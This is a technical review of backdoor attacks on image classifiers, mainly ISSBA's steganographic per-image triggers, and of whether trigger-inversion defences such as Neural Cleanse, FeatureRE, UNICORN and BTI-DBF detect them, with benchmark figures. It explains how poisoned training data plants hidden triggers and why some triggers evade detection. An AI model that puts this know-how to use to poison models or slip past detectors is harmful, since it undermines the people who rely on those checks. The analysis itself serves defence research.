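Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. In *Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used it to make a backdoor trigger. Their attack hides a short text string in each picture as faint noise that differs from picture to picture. Later papers call the attack ISSBA, for invisible sample-specific backdoor attack.

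Two neural networks, trained together on clean pictures, produce the noise. The encoder takes a picture and the string and returns a copy of the picture with the string hidden in it. The decoder tries to read the string from the copy. Training keeps the copy close to the original and the string readable, and the attack then uses only the encoder. The string represents the target label and can be its name, its number or a random character. If T(x) is the noise that the encoder adds to a picture x, the triggered picture is

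x' = x + T(x)

The attacker adds this noise to some training pictures and gives them the target label. The victim then trains a classifier on the data in the usual way. Unlike in the input-aware attack, the attacker does not control the training or choose the classifier's architecture or training schedule.

ISSBA's poisoned data include no wrong-trigger images, so the classifier isn't trained to ignore noise made for a different image. Neural Cleanse caught both WaNet and the input-aware attack when Nguyen and Tran left such images out of training, so one might expect it to catch ISSBA too.

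### The 2020 experiments

Li and colleagues used 224 × 224 pixel pictures from 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and 100 people in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures and trained a ResNet-18 network on each dataset. For comparison, they also trained models with a mostly white 20 × 20 pixel square as the trigger, either opaque or at 10% opacity (the blended attack).

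| Trigger | Attack success rate (ImageNet / faces) | Signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (ImageNet / faces) | Largest change, out of 255 (ImageNet / faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 99.7% / 100% | 25.6 / 25.6 | 236 / 230 |
| Square at 10% opacity | 95.8% / 99.1% | 45.8 / 45.7 | 23 / 23 |
| ISSBA noise | 99.5% / 100% | 27.2 / 28.7 | 83 / 91 |

ISSBA lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.8 on faces. Its success rate stayed above 95% when Li and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the training pictures. Once the encoder had added its noise, the backdoor also worked on at least 99.9% of photographs from another collection, and even on pictures made of random pixel values. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise some property of the encoder's noise, whatever the picture showed.

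Li and colleagues report that ISSBA resisted Neural Cleanse better than two attacks that used a white square as the trigger, because it had a lower anomaly index. The inverted triggers for those two attacks contained a similar white square in the same corner as the real one, while those for ISSBA looked meaningless.

The results were less clear with a second network, VGG-16. ISSBA again had the lowest index of the three attacks on ImageNet, but it had the highest on faces. Li and colleagues still count this as resistance, because they consider Neural Cleanse successful only if the index is high and the inverted trigger is close to the attacker's.

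A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor doesn't need the inverted trigger to resemble the attacker's. In the 2019 experiments, the inverted trigger for Trojan Square looked nothing like the original, yet the test correctly flagged the target label. Appearance is an especially poor criterion for ISSBA because the attacker's noise has no recognizable pattern, so a perfect recovery and a failed search could both look meaningless. A better check is to add the inverted trigger to new pictures and count how many the model assigns to the target label.

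### Why an invisible trigger can have a large mask

The signal-to-noise ratios in the table give a rough estimate of the mask norm for ISSBA. If r is the root-mean-square change in brightness steps out of 255, the ratio in decibels is

20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

A ratio of 27.2 therefore means a change of about 11.1 steps, and 28.7 means about 9.4. The opaque square's ratio of 25.6 corresponds to 13.3 steps, so the noise and the square are almost equally large by this measure. But the square's change is confined to 400 pixels, while the noise is spread over all 50,176.

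At a mid-grey pixel, a change of δ requires a mask value of at least 2|δ|, where δ is a fraction of the full brightness range. If every pixel changed by the root-mean-square amount, the noise would need a mask norm of

- 2 × (11.1 / 255) × 50,176 ≈ 4,400 on ImageNet
- 2 × (9.4 / 255) × 50,176 ≈ 3,700 on faces.

The average change is smaller than the root-mean-square change, typically by 20% to 30% for random noise, which lowers these estimates to about 2,600 to 3,500. Other simplifications make the estimates too low. If the noise brightens and darkens pixels equally often, lighter and darker pixels need larger mask values on average than mid-grey ones. The three colour channels also share one mask value, which must be large enough for the channel that changes most. The noise therefore needs several thousand mask units, compared with 400 for the opaque square and 40 for the square at 10% opacity.

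The estimate depends on how evenly the noise is spread. If every altered pixel changed by the largest amount in the table, the same signal-to-noise ratio would require only about 900 altered pixels on ImageNet and 540 on faces, with norms of about 590 and 380. Such concentration is unlikely, because *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) found that ISSBA altered 16,382 of the 16,384 pixels in tests on 128 × 128 face images.

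The noise in that implementation was much fainter than in the original, changing pixels by at most 4% of the brightness range. Its mask norm would be at most about 1,300 at mid-grey and could be much lower. Networks often failed to learn the backdoor when 1% of the training data was poisoned. On faces, the noise worked on 87.5% of pictures with a VGG-16 network but only 1% with a ResNet-18. Results for "ISSBA" can therefore describe triggers of different strengths, and a low anomaly index means little if the backdoor doesn't work.

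Invisibility alone doesn't defeat the test, because other invisible triggers have small masks. The trigger proposed in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* changes 1,600 pixels of a face by at most 8 steps out of 255. At mid-grey, this takes a mask of about 100 units, a quarter of the size needed for an opaque 20 × 20 square. When 20 people tried to pick the altered picture out of groups of five, they were right 23% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse could recover one of its invisible triggers, designed to alter few pixels, when that trigger worked on all classes.

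Measures of visibility also disagree with one another and with human judgement. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks and found that small patches can seem inconspicuous when pixel changes are summed, but conspicuous when measured by the largest single change. Li and colleagues found that the square at 10% opacity had the best numerical scores for stealth, but they still considered it quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

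### Noise made for another picture

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two different pictures receive different triggers. Unlike the definition of the input-aware attack, this one doesn't require non-reusability, so an attack would qualify even if its triggers differed by only one brightness step at one pixel and each worked on every picture.

Whether an attack is sample-specific also depends on what counts as the trigger. WaNet applies the same displacement field to every picture, but *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as sample-specific because the resulting pixel changes differ between pictures. By that standard, even an opaque white patch would be sample-specific, since it brightens a dark pixel more than a light one. Neural Cleanse depends on whether a single mask and pattern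 can activate the backdoor on nearly all pictures.

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the noise transfers. For each test picture x, they randomly chose another picture x', computed the noise for x' and added it to x. They then counted how often the model assigned the result to the target label.

| Noise added to each picture | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Made for that picture | 99.5% | 100% |
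| Made for another picture | 23.3% | 98.1% |

On ImageNet, noise made for one image usually failed on another, even though the model hadn't been trained on wrong-trigger images to ignore it. It still worked far more often than the roughly 0.5% expected by chance with 200 classes. We can't tell from the average whether most noise patterns worked on a few other images each or a few patterns worked on nearly all of them. In the second case, a shared trigger would exist on ImageNet too.

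On faces, the noise was almost fully reusable, with a 98.1% success rate on other pictures. Some patches in the 2019 experiments had a similar rate, about 97%, and Neural Cleanse detected them. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise transfers because most facial features are similar. They also aligned the faces and cropped them to the centre, which may have contributed. The encoder may produce similar noise for similar pictures, or the classifier may recognise the hidden string even when the noise differs. Comparing the noise patterns directly would help distinguish these explanations.

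### The claim that defences need a shared trigger

Li and colleagues argue that the main backdoor defences of the time, including Neural Cleanse, all depended on the trigger being the same for every picture. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious one and checks whether the prediction stays the same. SentiNet looks for an image region that is important to the classifier across different pictures. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that it works because a simple fixed trigger needs only a few neurons of its own. They conclude that ISSBA bypasses these defences because its trigger differs from picture to picture.

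Later papers repeated the argument. Zhu, Li and colleagues state that sample-specific attacks can easily bypass most defences for this reason. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) make the same claim in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* and also treat the triggers of both ISSBA and the input-aware attack as non-reusable. For ISSBA, this contradicts the result on faces, where borrowed noise succeeded 98.1% of the time. It fits the ImageNet result better, although borrowed noise still worked there in nearly a quarter of cases.

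The face result is a problem for the original explanation. If ISSBA resisted Neural Cleanse because each trigger was specific to its picture, most of that resistance should have disappeared on faces, where most of the triggers worked on other pictures. Yet Li and colleagues reported that the ResNet-18 face model was also more resistant than the models with square triggers. Sample-specificity may explain the ImageNet result, but something else must explain at least part of the face result.

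The form of the trigger probably isn't the main obstacle. A mask and a pattern can't add exactly the same noise to every picture, but they can change every pixel in the right direction. A warp is harder to imitate because it brightens the same position in some pictures and darkens it in others.

### Size as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the face result is the trigger's size. If one noise pattern works on nearly every face, a single mask can probably imitate it, but that mask would have a norm of around 3,000. The inequality s(t) ≤ |T| then only limits the target label's smallest mask to a norm of roughly 3,000, and clean labels may have masks that small or smaller. The two squares have norms of 400 and 40, so Neural Cleanse was much more likely to find an unusually small mask for them.

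The comparison with the squares cannot separate the two explanations on ImageNet, because both squares are small and the same on every image, while the noise is large and mostly cannot be reused across images. The comparison lacks a trigger that is as large as the noise but the same on every image.

*CLIP-Inspector* provides some evidence on such triggers, though none of the four attacks it tests on CLIP, a model that links images and text, generates a separate trigger for each image. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495 in separating backdoored from clean models, which is no better than chance. A search for one added noise pattern, limited to 4 brightness steps per pixel, reached 0.973. At mid-grey, changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 4 steps requires about 1,570 mask units, so a pattern that is tiny by the new search's per-pixel measure would be large by Neural Cleanse's mask measure.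 According to the paper, searches based on the L1 norm tend to push a few pixels to extreme values and so fail to reconstruct faint triggers that cover the whole image.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because *CLIP-Inspector* also ranks labels differently, using how often the recovered noise works and how easily the search succeeds rather than the size of a mask. One of the four attacks, WaNet, also violates the premise about form. And the attacker trains only a small network that adjusts CLIP's text prompts, so the backdoor works differently from one in an ordinary classifier. Still, the results show that Neural Cleanse can fail badly when no trigger is generated per image. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) similarly reports relatively low scores for some classic inversion methods on large triggers, such as a sine wave.

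But the triggers of Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark were about as large as the estimates for ISSBA, and Neural Cleanse still flagged both models because it found much smaller masks. The trigger's size can therefore explain why Neural Cleanse might miss ISSBA, but the result depends on what smaller changes the model has learned to respond to.

The VGG-16 result supports this view. The faces and the kind of noise were the same as for ResNet-18, but ISSBA's index was higher than those of the two squares instead of lower. If the high index belonged to the target label, the VGG-16 model had probably learned a small shortcut that the search could find. Neither the size of the attacker's noise nor its variation between pictures explains this difference, unless the noise transferred much less well on one network than on the other.

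Li and colleagues also tried DF-TND, a detector that applies a universal adversarial attack and looks for the label whose score rises most. The target label did not show the largest rise on either dataset, even after they tuned the detector to give it the best chance. On faces, the transfer test had already found changes that work on most pictures, so this result does not show that no shared change activates the backdoor. DF-TND's attack includes a setting that favours sparse changes, so it may miss noise that covers the whole image for much the same reason as Neural Cleanse.

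Models that Zhu, Li and colleagues trained for another purpose could help to settle the question. They took the noise from one ISSBA picture and added it unchanged to every poisoned picture, and did this separately with the noise from three different pictures. On 100 ImageNet classes, these fixed triggers had a higher success rate than the usual ISSBA noise at every poisoning rate, and the gap exceeded 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. They also proved, for a simplified model of a neural network and added noise, that the expected confidence in the target label is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with varying ones.

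The fixed noise is about as large as the varying noise but is the same on every picture, so running Neural Cleanse on models trained with each would show how much the variation matters. The models would need similar attack success rates, since the fixed noise is easier to learn. If both kinds of model had equally low anomaly indices, the size of the noise would be enough to explain why Neural Cleanse fails. If only the models trained with fixed noise exceeded 2, the variation would matter, as Li and colleagues claim. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker noise would show how the index depends on size.

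## Do the failures hold up in independent tests?

Most of the evidence that Neural Cleanse misses WaNet, the input-aware attack and ISSBA comes from the papers that introduced these attacks. Researchers who propose an attack want it to evade defences, and they choose the networks, the training schedule and the Neural Cleanse implementation. A benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under the same settings is a more neutral test.

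In *BackdoorBench* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks against nine defences on four datasets and five networks. They used five poisoning rates (the share of training images that carry the trigger), from 0.1% to 10%. Wu also co-invented ISSBA, listed in the benchmark as SSBA, so the benchmark is not fully independent of that attack, which makes results unfavourable to ISSBA more convincing.

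### Results on CIFAR-10

The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* by Wu, Chen and colleagues gives the full CIFAR-10 results. Neural Cleanse first tests whether the model has a backdoor. If it detects one, it fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean images, some of which carry the inverted trigger and their correct label. The tables list the attack success rate after this process instead of the anomaly index, but readers can still infer most of the detection results because Neural Cleanse leaves a model unchanged if it detects no backdoor.

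The table below shows attack success rates before and after Neural Cleanse, in per cent. Brackets mark backdoors that never worked on most images.

| Network and poisoning rate | ISSBA | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 97.9 → 0.6 | 98.3 → 0.8 | 89.7 → 7.5 |
| VGG-19, 10% | 91.9, unchanged | 94.6, unchanged | 88.9, unchanged |
| MobileNetV3-Large, 10% | 85.1 → 4.0 | 89.2 → 4.4 | 70.9, unchanged |
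| DenseNet-161, 10% | 84.1 → 8.5 | 94.4, unchanged | 73.8 → 1.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3, 10% | (24.4, unchanged) | 95.0 → 54.8 | (7.9, unchanged) |
| PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | 94.9 → 0.8 | 90.2, unchanged | 85.5, unchanged |
| VGG-19, 5% | 81.2 → 2.3 | 71.7 → 2.9 | (4.0, unchanged) |

The backdoor worked on most images in 18 of these models. Neural Cleanse changed 11 of the 18: five of six with ISSBA, four of seven with the input-aware attack and two of five with WaNet. When the trigger was a white 3 × 3 patch, it repaired all six models in which the backdoor worked. The three attacks are therefore harder for Neural Cleanse than a small patch, but it doesn't always miss them.

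### Whether the search found the attacker's label

If a model changed, Neural Cleanse had flagged a label, but not necessarily the backdoor's target. Fine-tuning could have removed the backdoor even if the flagged label was clean. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on clean images alone, which helps to separate the two cases. The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for the 11 changed models.

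| Model | After fine-tuning alone | After Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| ISSBA, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| ISSBA, PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | 87.5 | 0.8 |
| ISSBA, DenseNet-161, 10% | 32.8 | 8.5 |
| ISSBA, VGG-19, 5% | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| ISSBA, MobileNetV3-Large, 10% | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Input-aware, VGG-19, 5% | 67.7 | 2.9 |
| Input-aware, MobileNetV3-Large, 10% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Input-aware, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
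| Input-aware, EfficientNet-B3, 10% | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| WaNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| WaNet, DenseNet-161, 10% | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The inverted trigger made a large difference in four of the five ISSBA models and one of the four input-aware models, so the search had probably found a change that exploits the backdoor in those models. In the other three input-aware models and both WaNet models, fine-tuning alone did nearly as well or better, so a false alarm on a clean label could explain the result.

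Even a large difference isn't proof, since training on any strong change to the images might weaken a backdoor. The benchmark also tests each defence only on attacked models, so it doesn't show how often this implementation flags a clean model.

### Whole-image triggers that never vary

Three of the eight attacks in the 2022 benchmark use a trigger that covers the whole image but is the same on every image. One blends in a cartoon picture at 20% opacity, and reproducing it on a 32 × 32 image requires a mask norm of about 205. Another, SIG, adds a wave of stripes. If the wave rises and falls by 40 brightness steps out of 255, as its settings suggest, reproducing it on a mid-grey image requires a mask norm of about 200. The third, LF, adds a smooth pattern derived from a universal adversarial perturbation.

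On the same seven combinations of network and poisoning rate, Neural Cleanse repaired five models with the blended picture and five with the smooth pattern, but only one with the stripes. It did worse on the fixed stripes than on ISSBA's varying noise. Varying the trigger between images is thus neither necessary nor sufficient to evade Neural Cleanse.

The different results for the blended picture and the stripes also show that the attacker's mask norm alone does not predict detection. SIG also poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. This may matter because the model could learn a different kind of shortcut than it does when images from other classes are relabeled as the target class.

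### Why results disagree

Chance is one reason, since each figure in the tables comes from a single run. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on PreAct-ResNet18 with five random seeds, they found detection "very unstable". The attack success rate fell sharply when Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and stayed high when it didn't. Random variation may also explain why Neural Cleanse changed the input-aware model at 10% poisoning but not at 5% on PreAct-ResNet18, and at 5% but not at 10% on VGG-19.

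The poisoning rate also affects how easily a backdoor can be removed. Fine-tuning alone cut the input-aware attack's success on PreAct-ResNet18 to 1.7% at 10% poisoning, but left it at 89.3% at 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation from another attack, where the heavily poisoned model fitted the clean fine-tuning images less well (92% accuracy against 99%), so fine-tuning changed it more. At very low poisoning rates, there may be little backdoor to remove. ISSBA worked on only 1.6% of images at 0.1% poisoning and 35.7% at 0.5%, so a low success rate after a defence would be weak evidence that the defence had worked.

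A lack of wrong-trigger images cannot explain the detections, because the benchmark used them in the same proportions as the original papers, with one per triggered image in the input-aware attack and two in WaNet. But its training differed in that it left out data augmentation, the random changes to training images that usually improve accuracy. It also lists 100 training epochs (passes through the data) for CIFAR-10, while the classifier's learning rate in these two attacks was not due to fall until epoch 100.

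The resulting WaNet model had 91.3% accuracy on clean images and an attack success rate of 89.7%, compared with 94.2% and 99.6% in the original. It may have kept a simple shortcut that longer training on wrong-trigger images would have removed. Retraining it on the original schedule and running the same implementation of Neural Cleanse would test this.

The choice of score matters too. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, Neural Cleanse cut ISSBA's success rate from 97.6% to 8.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 46.2%. The attack success rate alone makes this look like a good repair. The extended benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), also called *BackdoorBench*, includes a score that counts both changes:

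(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Each fall is written as a fraction, and a rise counts as zero. The damaged transformer scores (0.894 − 0.501 + 1)/2, or about 0.70. A model that Neural Cleanse leaves unchanged scores 0.5, so an average well above zero doesn't show that the method detected most backdoors.

The number of classes can also distort these scores. If clean mask norms followed a normal distribution, the chance of at least one clean label falling below the usual cut-off would be about 19% with 10 classes, 62% with 43 and 99% with 200. Real norms don't follow this distribution closely, but false alarms still become more likely as classes are added, and in BackdoorBench any alarm leads to fine-tuning. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 images, than on the three smaller datasets.

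### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI rounds

IARPA's competition tested trigger inversion on a larger scale, though not on these three attacks. Reese and colleagues report that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They list three teams' scores from 17 rounds between June 2020 and April 2024, covering images, text, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and large language models. In the five image-classification rounds, the best AUC ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

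These scores come from later methods, not the original Neural Cleanse, which was often too slow for the competition. In a round on models that locate objects in pictures, scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit was 10 minutes.

Implementation mattered even among the later methods. In the February 2021 image round, two teams reached AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93, while a third reached 0.61 on the same task. In the second round, the third team had an AUC of 0.71, so its detector ranked the models better than chance. But its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being infected.

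The image rounds used polygons and colour filters as triggers, so high scores there are little evidence of how well a method handles warps or triggers generated for each image. In one later round, teams typically detected the filters with surrogate models and used inversion mainly for the polygons, so a good overall score doesn't show that inversion can recover even a filter.

Reese and colleagues warn that the assumption of a consistent, small trigger may not hold for complex or adaptive triggers, and that triggers designed to look like ordinary data can be hard to recover by inversion. By "small" they mean small in feature space, the model's internal representation of an image. This is a looser condition than a small mask, because a warp that alters hundreds of pixels could in principle be a small change in feature space. A search that measured size in feature space might therefore find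 such a warp.

### Shortcuts in models that nobody attacked

The competition also produced evidence about accidental weaknesses in clean models. Reese and colleagues call these natural vulnerabilities, since "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. They looked for candidates among the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged in their best submissions. These misjudged models made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models in each of the first 12 rounds, or 126 of 1,730 in total. The rate was about 5% in the five image-classification rounds.

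A misjudged model does not necessarily have a shortcut. Some of the detectors did not use inversion, and a detector may do badly on unfamiliar training data. The candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered images, but not in every round.

A more direct experiment searched for patches that made traffic-sign classifiers consistently give the wrong label. The images were 256 × 256 pixels, and each search began with one randomly chosen class. A background patch of 48 × 48 pixels (3.5% of the image) worked well on both clean and infected models, but a 16 × 16 background patch typically worked on less than 20% of images.

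Small patches on the sign itself, which most resemble the competition's polygon triggers, distinguished infected models from clean ones better. Only infected models had a group of such patches with very high success rates. Among patches that worked on more than 80% of images and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the attacker's label. In one case, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a colour filter, so a small patch could also activate at least one filter backdoor.

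After Reese and colleagues excluded the patches that had recovered a planted trigger, clean and infected models looked much the same. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that it is still fair to score detectors on how well they tell clean models from infected ones.

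That conclusion depends on reliability as well as size, and planted backdoors are not always so reliable. In BackdoorBench, WaNet worked on 71% to 90% of images in the models where it was successfully planted, so a 99% success threshold would reject even the attacker's own warp. Lowering the threshold would also admit more natural shortcuts.

Neural Cleanse compares labels to find the infected one, so a small natural shortcut on a clean label can raise a false alarm, and many such shortcuts can hide the infected label, just as many planted backdoors can. The patch experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because each patch had to work on only one class, while Neural Cleanse needs a mask that works on all classes.

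Some natural vulnerabilities are not patches. Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed significantly between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. A mask and pattern could not express most changes in lighting. A search that could express them would also find more shortcuts in clean models, as with colour filters.

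### How far the word "fails" applies

Neural Cleanse has often missed WaNet's backdoor. Nguyen and Tran reported a miss on every dataset, and BackdoorBench found misses in three of five models. But in the run closest to the original, which used CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning and network code from WaNet's own repository, Neural Cleanse flagged the model. Fine-tuning explains much of the repair, so it is uncertain whether Neural Cleanse flagged the right label. Five runs are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of a flag, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 5% to 85%.

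Independent results conflict for the input-aware attack. In BackdoorBench, Neural Cleanse flagged four of seven models, which gives an interval of 18% to 90% for its detection rate. *BAN* reports that it flagged none of 60. Even if the true rate were 18%, the chance of missing all 60 would be less than one in 100,000. The two tests must therefore differ in their models or their implementation of Neural Cleanse, and a claim that it "fails" on this attack should specify the models and the implementation.

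The evidence that trigger inversion fails is weakest for ISSBA. The original evidence was mainly that ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than two white-square triggers, and on one of the two face models its index was higher. In BackdoorBench, inversion-based repair worked on five of six ISSBA models, and fine-tuning alone cannot explain most of those repairs. Wu and colleagues also found that ISSBA models are likely to respond to noise that encodes other strings, so the backdoor is less specific than its name suggests.

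However, the benchmark does not refute the original ISSBA result, because it used images of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 224 × 224 and its settings list a hidden message of only one bit. Noise of the same strength needs a mask 49 times as large on the bigger images, though the masks of clean labels probably grow too. Neural Cleanse may still miss ISSBA on large photographs, but those misses don't show that sample-specific noise defeats it in general.

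## What changing the trigger form or the size test repairs

Later inversion methods drop some of Neural Cleanse's assumptions, so the backdoors they newly detect help to show which assumptions caused its failures. For example, if a method detects filter backdoors once it can express filters, the mask-and-pattern form was probably an obstacle. But each method changes several things at once, so experiments that add or remove one part of a method are more informative than its overall score.

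### Why a freer trigger needs another constraint

Suppose a defender replaces the mask and pattern with a neural network F that can change each image in any way, and searches for an F that makes the model classify every image as y. A solution always exists, even for a clean model, because F can ignore its input and return the same picture of class y. Neural Cleanse rules out the equivalent solution, an opaque mask over the whole image, by penalising the mask norm, but a general transformation has no mask to penalise.

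Requiring F(x) to resemble x excludes this solution, but F can still compute a separate adversarial change for each image, which would fool a clean model too. A freer search therefore has to look for a property that backdoors have and adversarial changes lack. Three later methods, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, look for it in the model's features, the values that its last convolutional layer computes from an image.

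### FeatureRE: sharing in features instead of pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues split the classifier into a part A, which computes the features of an image, and a part B, which turns features into a label. For each candidate label y, FeatureRE then minimises

ℓ(y, B((1 − m)A(x) + mt))

This resembles the Neural Cleanse objective, but m and t now apply to features instead of pixels. t is the average of the features that the transformed images F(x) produce, so the search can't choose it freely. The transformed images must stay close to the originals and have nearly the same values as one another in the features that m selects, which can be at most 5% of all features.

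This relaxes the premises about form and sharing, because the triggers may look different on every image. It also relaxes the premise about size, because the default limit on pixel changes is loose. On CIFAR-10, the limit allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps out of 255. If every pixel of a mid-grey image changed by that much, the mask norm would be about 160, four times the cut-off in the released traffic-sign model.

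The table shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method flagged. Wang, Mei and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse, but K-arm uses the same kind of mask and pattern, and ABS adds a search for filters.

| Trigger | K-arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Nashville filter | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| WaNet | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 2 | 3 | 19 |

K-arm and ABS flagged none of 20 clean models, and FeatureRE flagged one. FeatureRE's gain over K-arm is largest for the filter and input-aware attacks. ABS achieves much of the same gain on the filter attack, which suggests that being able to express a filter matters. Its filter search helps little against the input-aware attack, where the trigger's form is not the obstacle. K-arm detected almost half of the WaNet models even though it cannot express a warp.

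The evidence on ISSBA is thin. FeatureRE flagged four of five ISSBA-backdoored models trained on ImageNet and none of five clean ones. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. The test also had no baseline, so a mask-and-pattern search might have flagged the same models.

FeatureRE also flagged nine of ten all-to-all backdoors. It searches pairs of source and target classes, which Neural Cleanse could also do in principle. The result therefore supports the earlier argument that the all-to-all failure comes from searching for one target across all classes.

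When Wang, Mei and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 0.05 to 0.15 and then 0.35, FeatureRE flagged more of the 20 input-aware models (18, 19 and then 20) but also more of the 20 clean ones (0, 1 and then 3). They also needed a separate check, the symmetric feature differencing described in the section on filters, to tell planted backdoors from universal adversarial patterns. The feature constraints alone evidently do not exclude every natural shortcut.

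The new premise can fail too. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained a patch backdoor to mix its features with those of the ordinary task, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, a drawback for the attacker.

### UNICORN: a mask in a learned space

*UNICORN* keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose the space in which they apply:

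x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt)

The function φ rewrites the image in another form, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the one Neural Cleanse uses.

A black-and-white filter shows what φ adds. The filter mixes the colour channels, which a mask over ordinary colour values can't do. But if φ describes each pixel by one brightness value and two colour values, a mask and a pattern can reproduce the filter exactly by keeping the brightness and replacing the two colour values with those of grey. This mask would cover two thirds of the values, while UNICORN limits the mask to 10% by default, so the actual search would have to find a more compact description or use an approximation.

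UNICORN trains two neural networks to learn φ and its inverse. Its search limits the mask, keeps the triggered image similar to the original, and requires that an unaltered image passed through both networks come out nearly the same. It also imposes a *disentanglement* constraint, which requires the model to predict the target label even when the features that respond to the trigger in one image are combined with the remaining features of another. UNICORN flags a label if the inverted trigger works on more than 90% of images.

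*UNICORN* compares this method directly with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, with 20 models of each kind.

| Models | Neural Cleanse flagged | UNICORN flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 19 | 19 |
| 1977 filter | 2 | 20 |
| WaNet | 8 | 18 |

The 1977 filter is another Instagram filter. UNICORN gains nothing on patches, as expected, and more on filters than on warps.

UNICORN also uses a different rule for flagging a label, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gain. On unseen images, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered worked 92% of the time for a patch, 64% to 74% for three filters and 62% for WaNet. The 90% threshold would generally still have missed the filters and the warp. However, the original Neural Cleanse procedure enlarges the mask until more than 99% of images flip, so the lower rates may mean that this implementation limited the mask more strictly, or that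 a mask fitted to ten images per class worked less well on new ones.

Two further experiments separate the effect of the trigger's form from that of disentanglement, the feature constraint. On models with the 1977 filter, *UNICORN* reports that adding disentanglement to Neural Cleanse raised detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%. In tests on a different network, removing disentanglement from UNICORN cut the success rate of its inverted triggers from 94% to 65% on average, and from 86% to 59% on WaNet. Disentanglement therefore helped little without the new trigger form, which itself worked much less well without disentanglement.

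Removing a constraint allows more solutions, so the best trigger available can't become worse. The drop in the second result must mean either that the search has more trouble finding a good trigger or that the trigger it finds does not carry over to new images. Disentanglement therefore seems to guide the search towards the backdoor rather than only filter out false solutions. Testing how well it prevents false alarms would require running both versions on clean models.

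### BTI-DBF: starting from the benign features

Xu, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier methods start from the wrong end. The defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so it should be easier to identify the features that the ordinary task uses and treat the rest as suspicious. Their method, BTI-DBF, first divides the features with a mask m by minimising

ℓ(y, B(mA(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)A(x)))

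where y is the correct label of x. The model should classify images correctly from the features that m keeps, called the benign features, and wrongly from the others.

In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a network that changes the suspicious features of an image as much as possible and the benign features as little as possible, while limiting the total change to the image. The search doesn't choose a target label. If the model assigns most of the changed images to one label, BTI-DBF takes that label as the target. An adversarial change can also alter the benign features, so protecting them helps rule out such changes, as the small mask did in Neural Cleanse.

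Xu, Huang and colleagues measured how often each method identified the correct target label. For each attack on each dataset, they trained ten models with different target labels and ran each method five times per model.

| Attack and dataset | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 36% | 32% | 34% | 100% |
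| WaNet, ImageNet | 20% | 34% | 28% | 100% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 22% | 24% | 32% | 100% |
| Input-aware, ImageNet | 18% | 22% | 32% | 100% |

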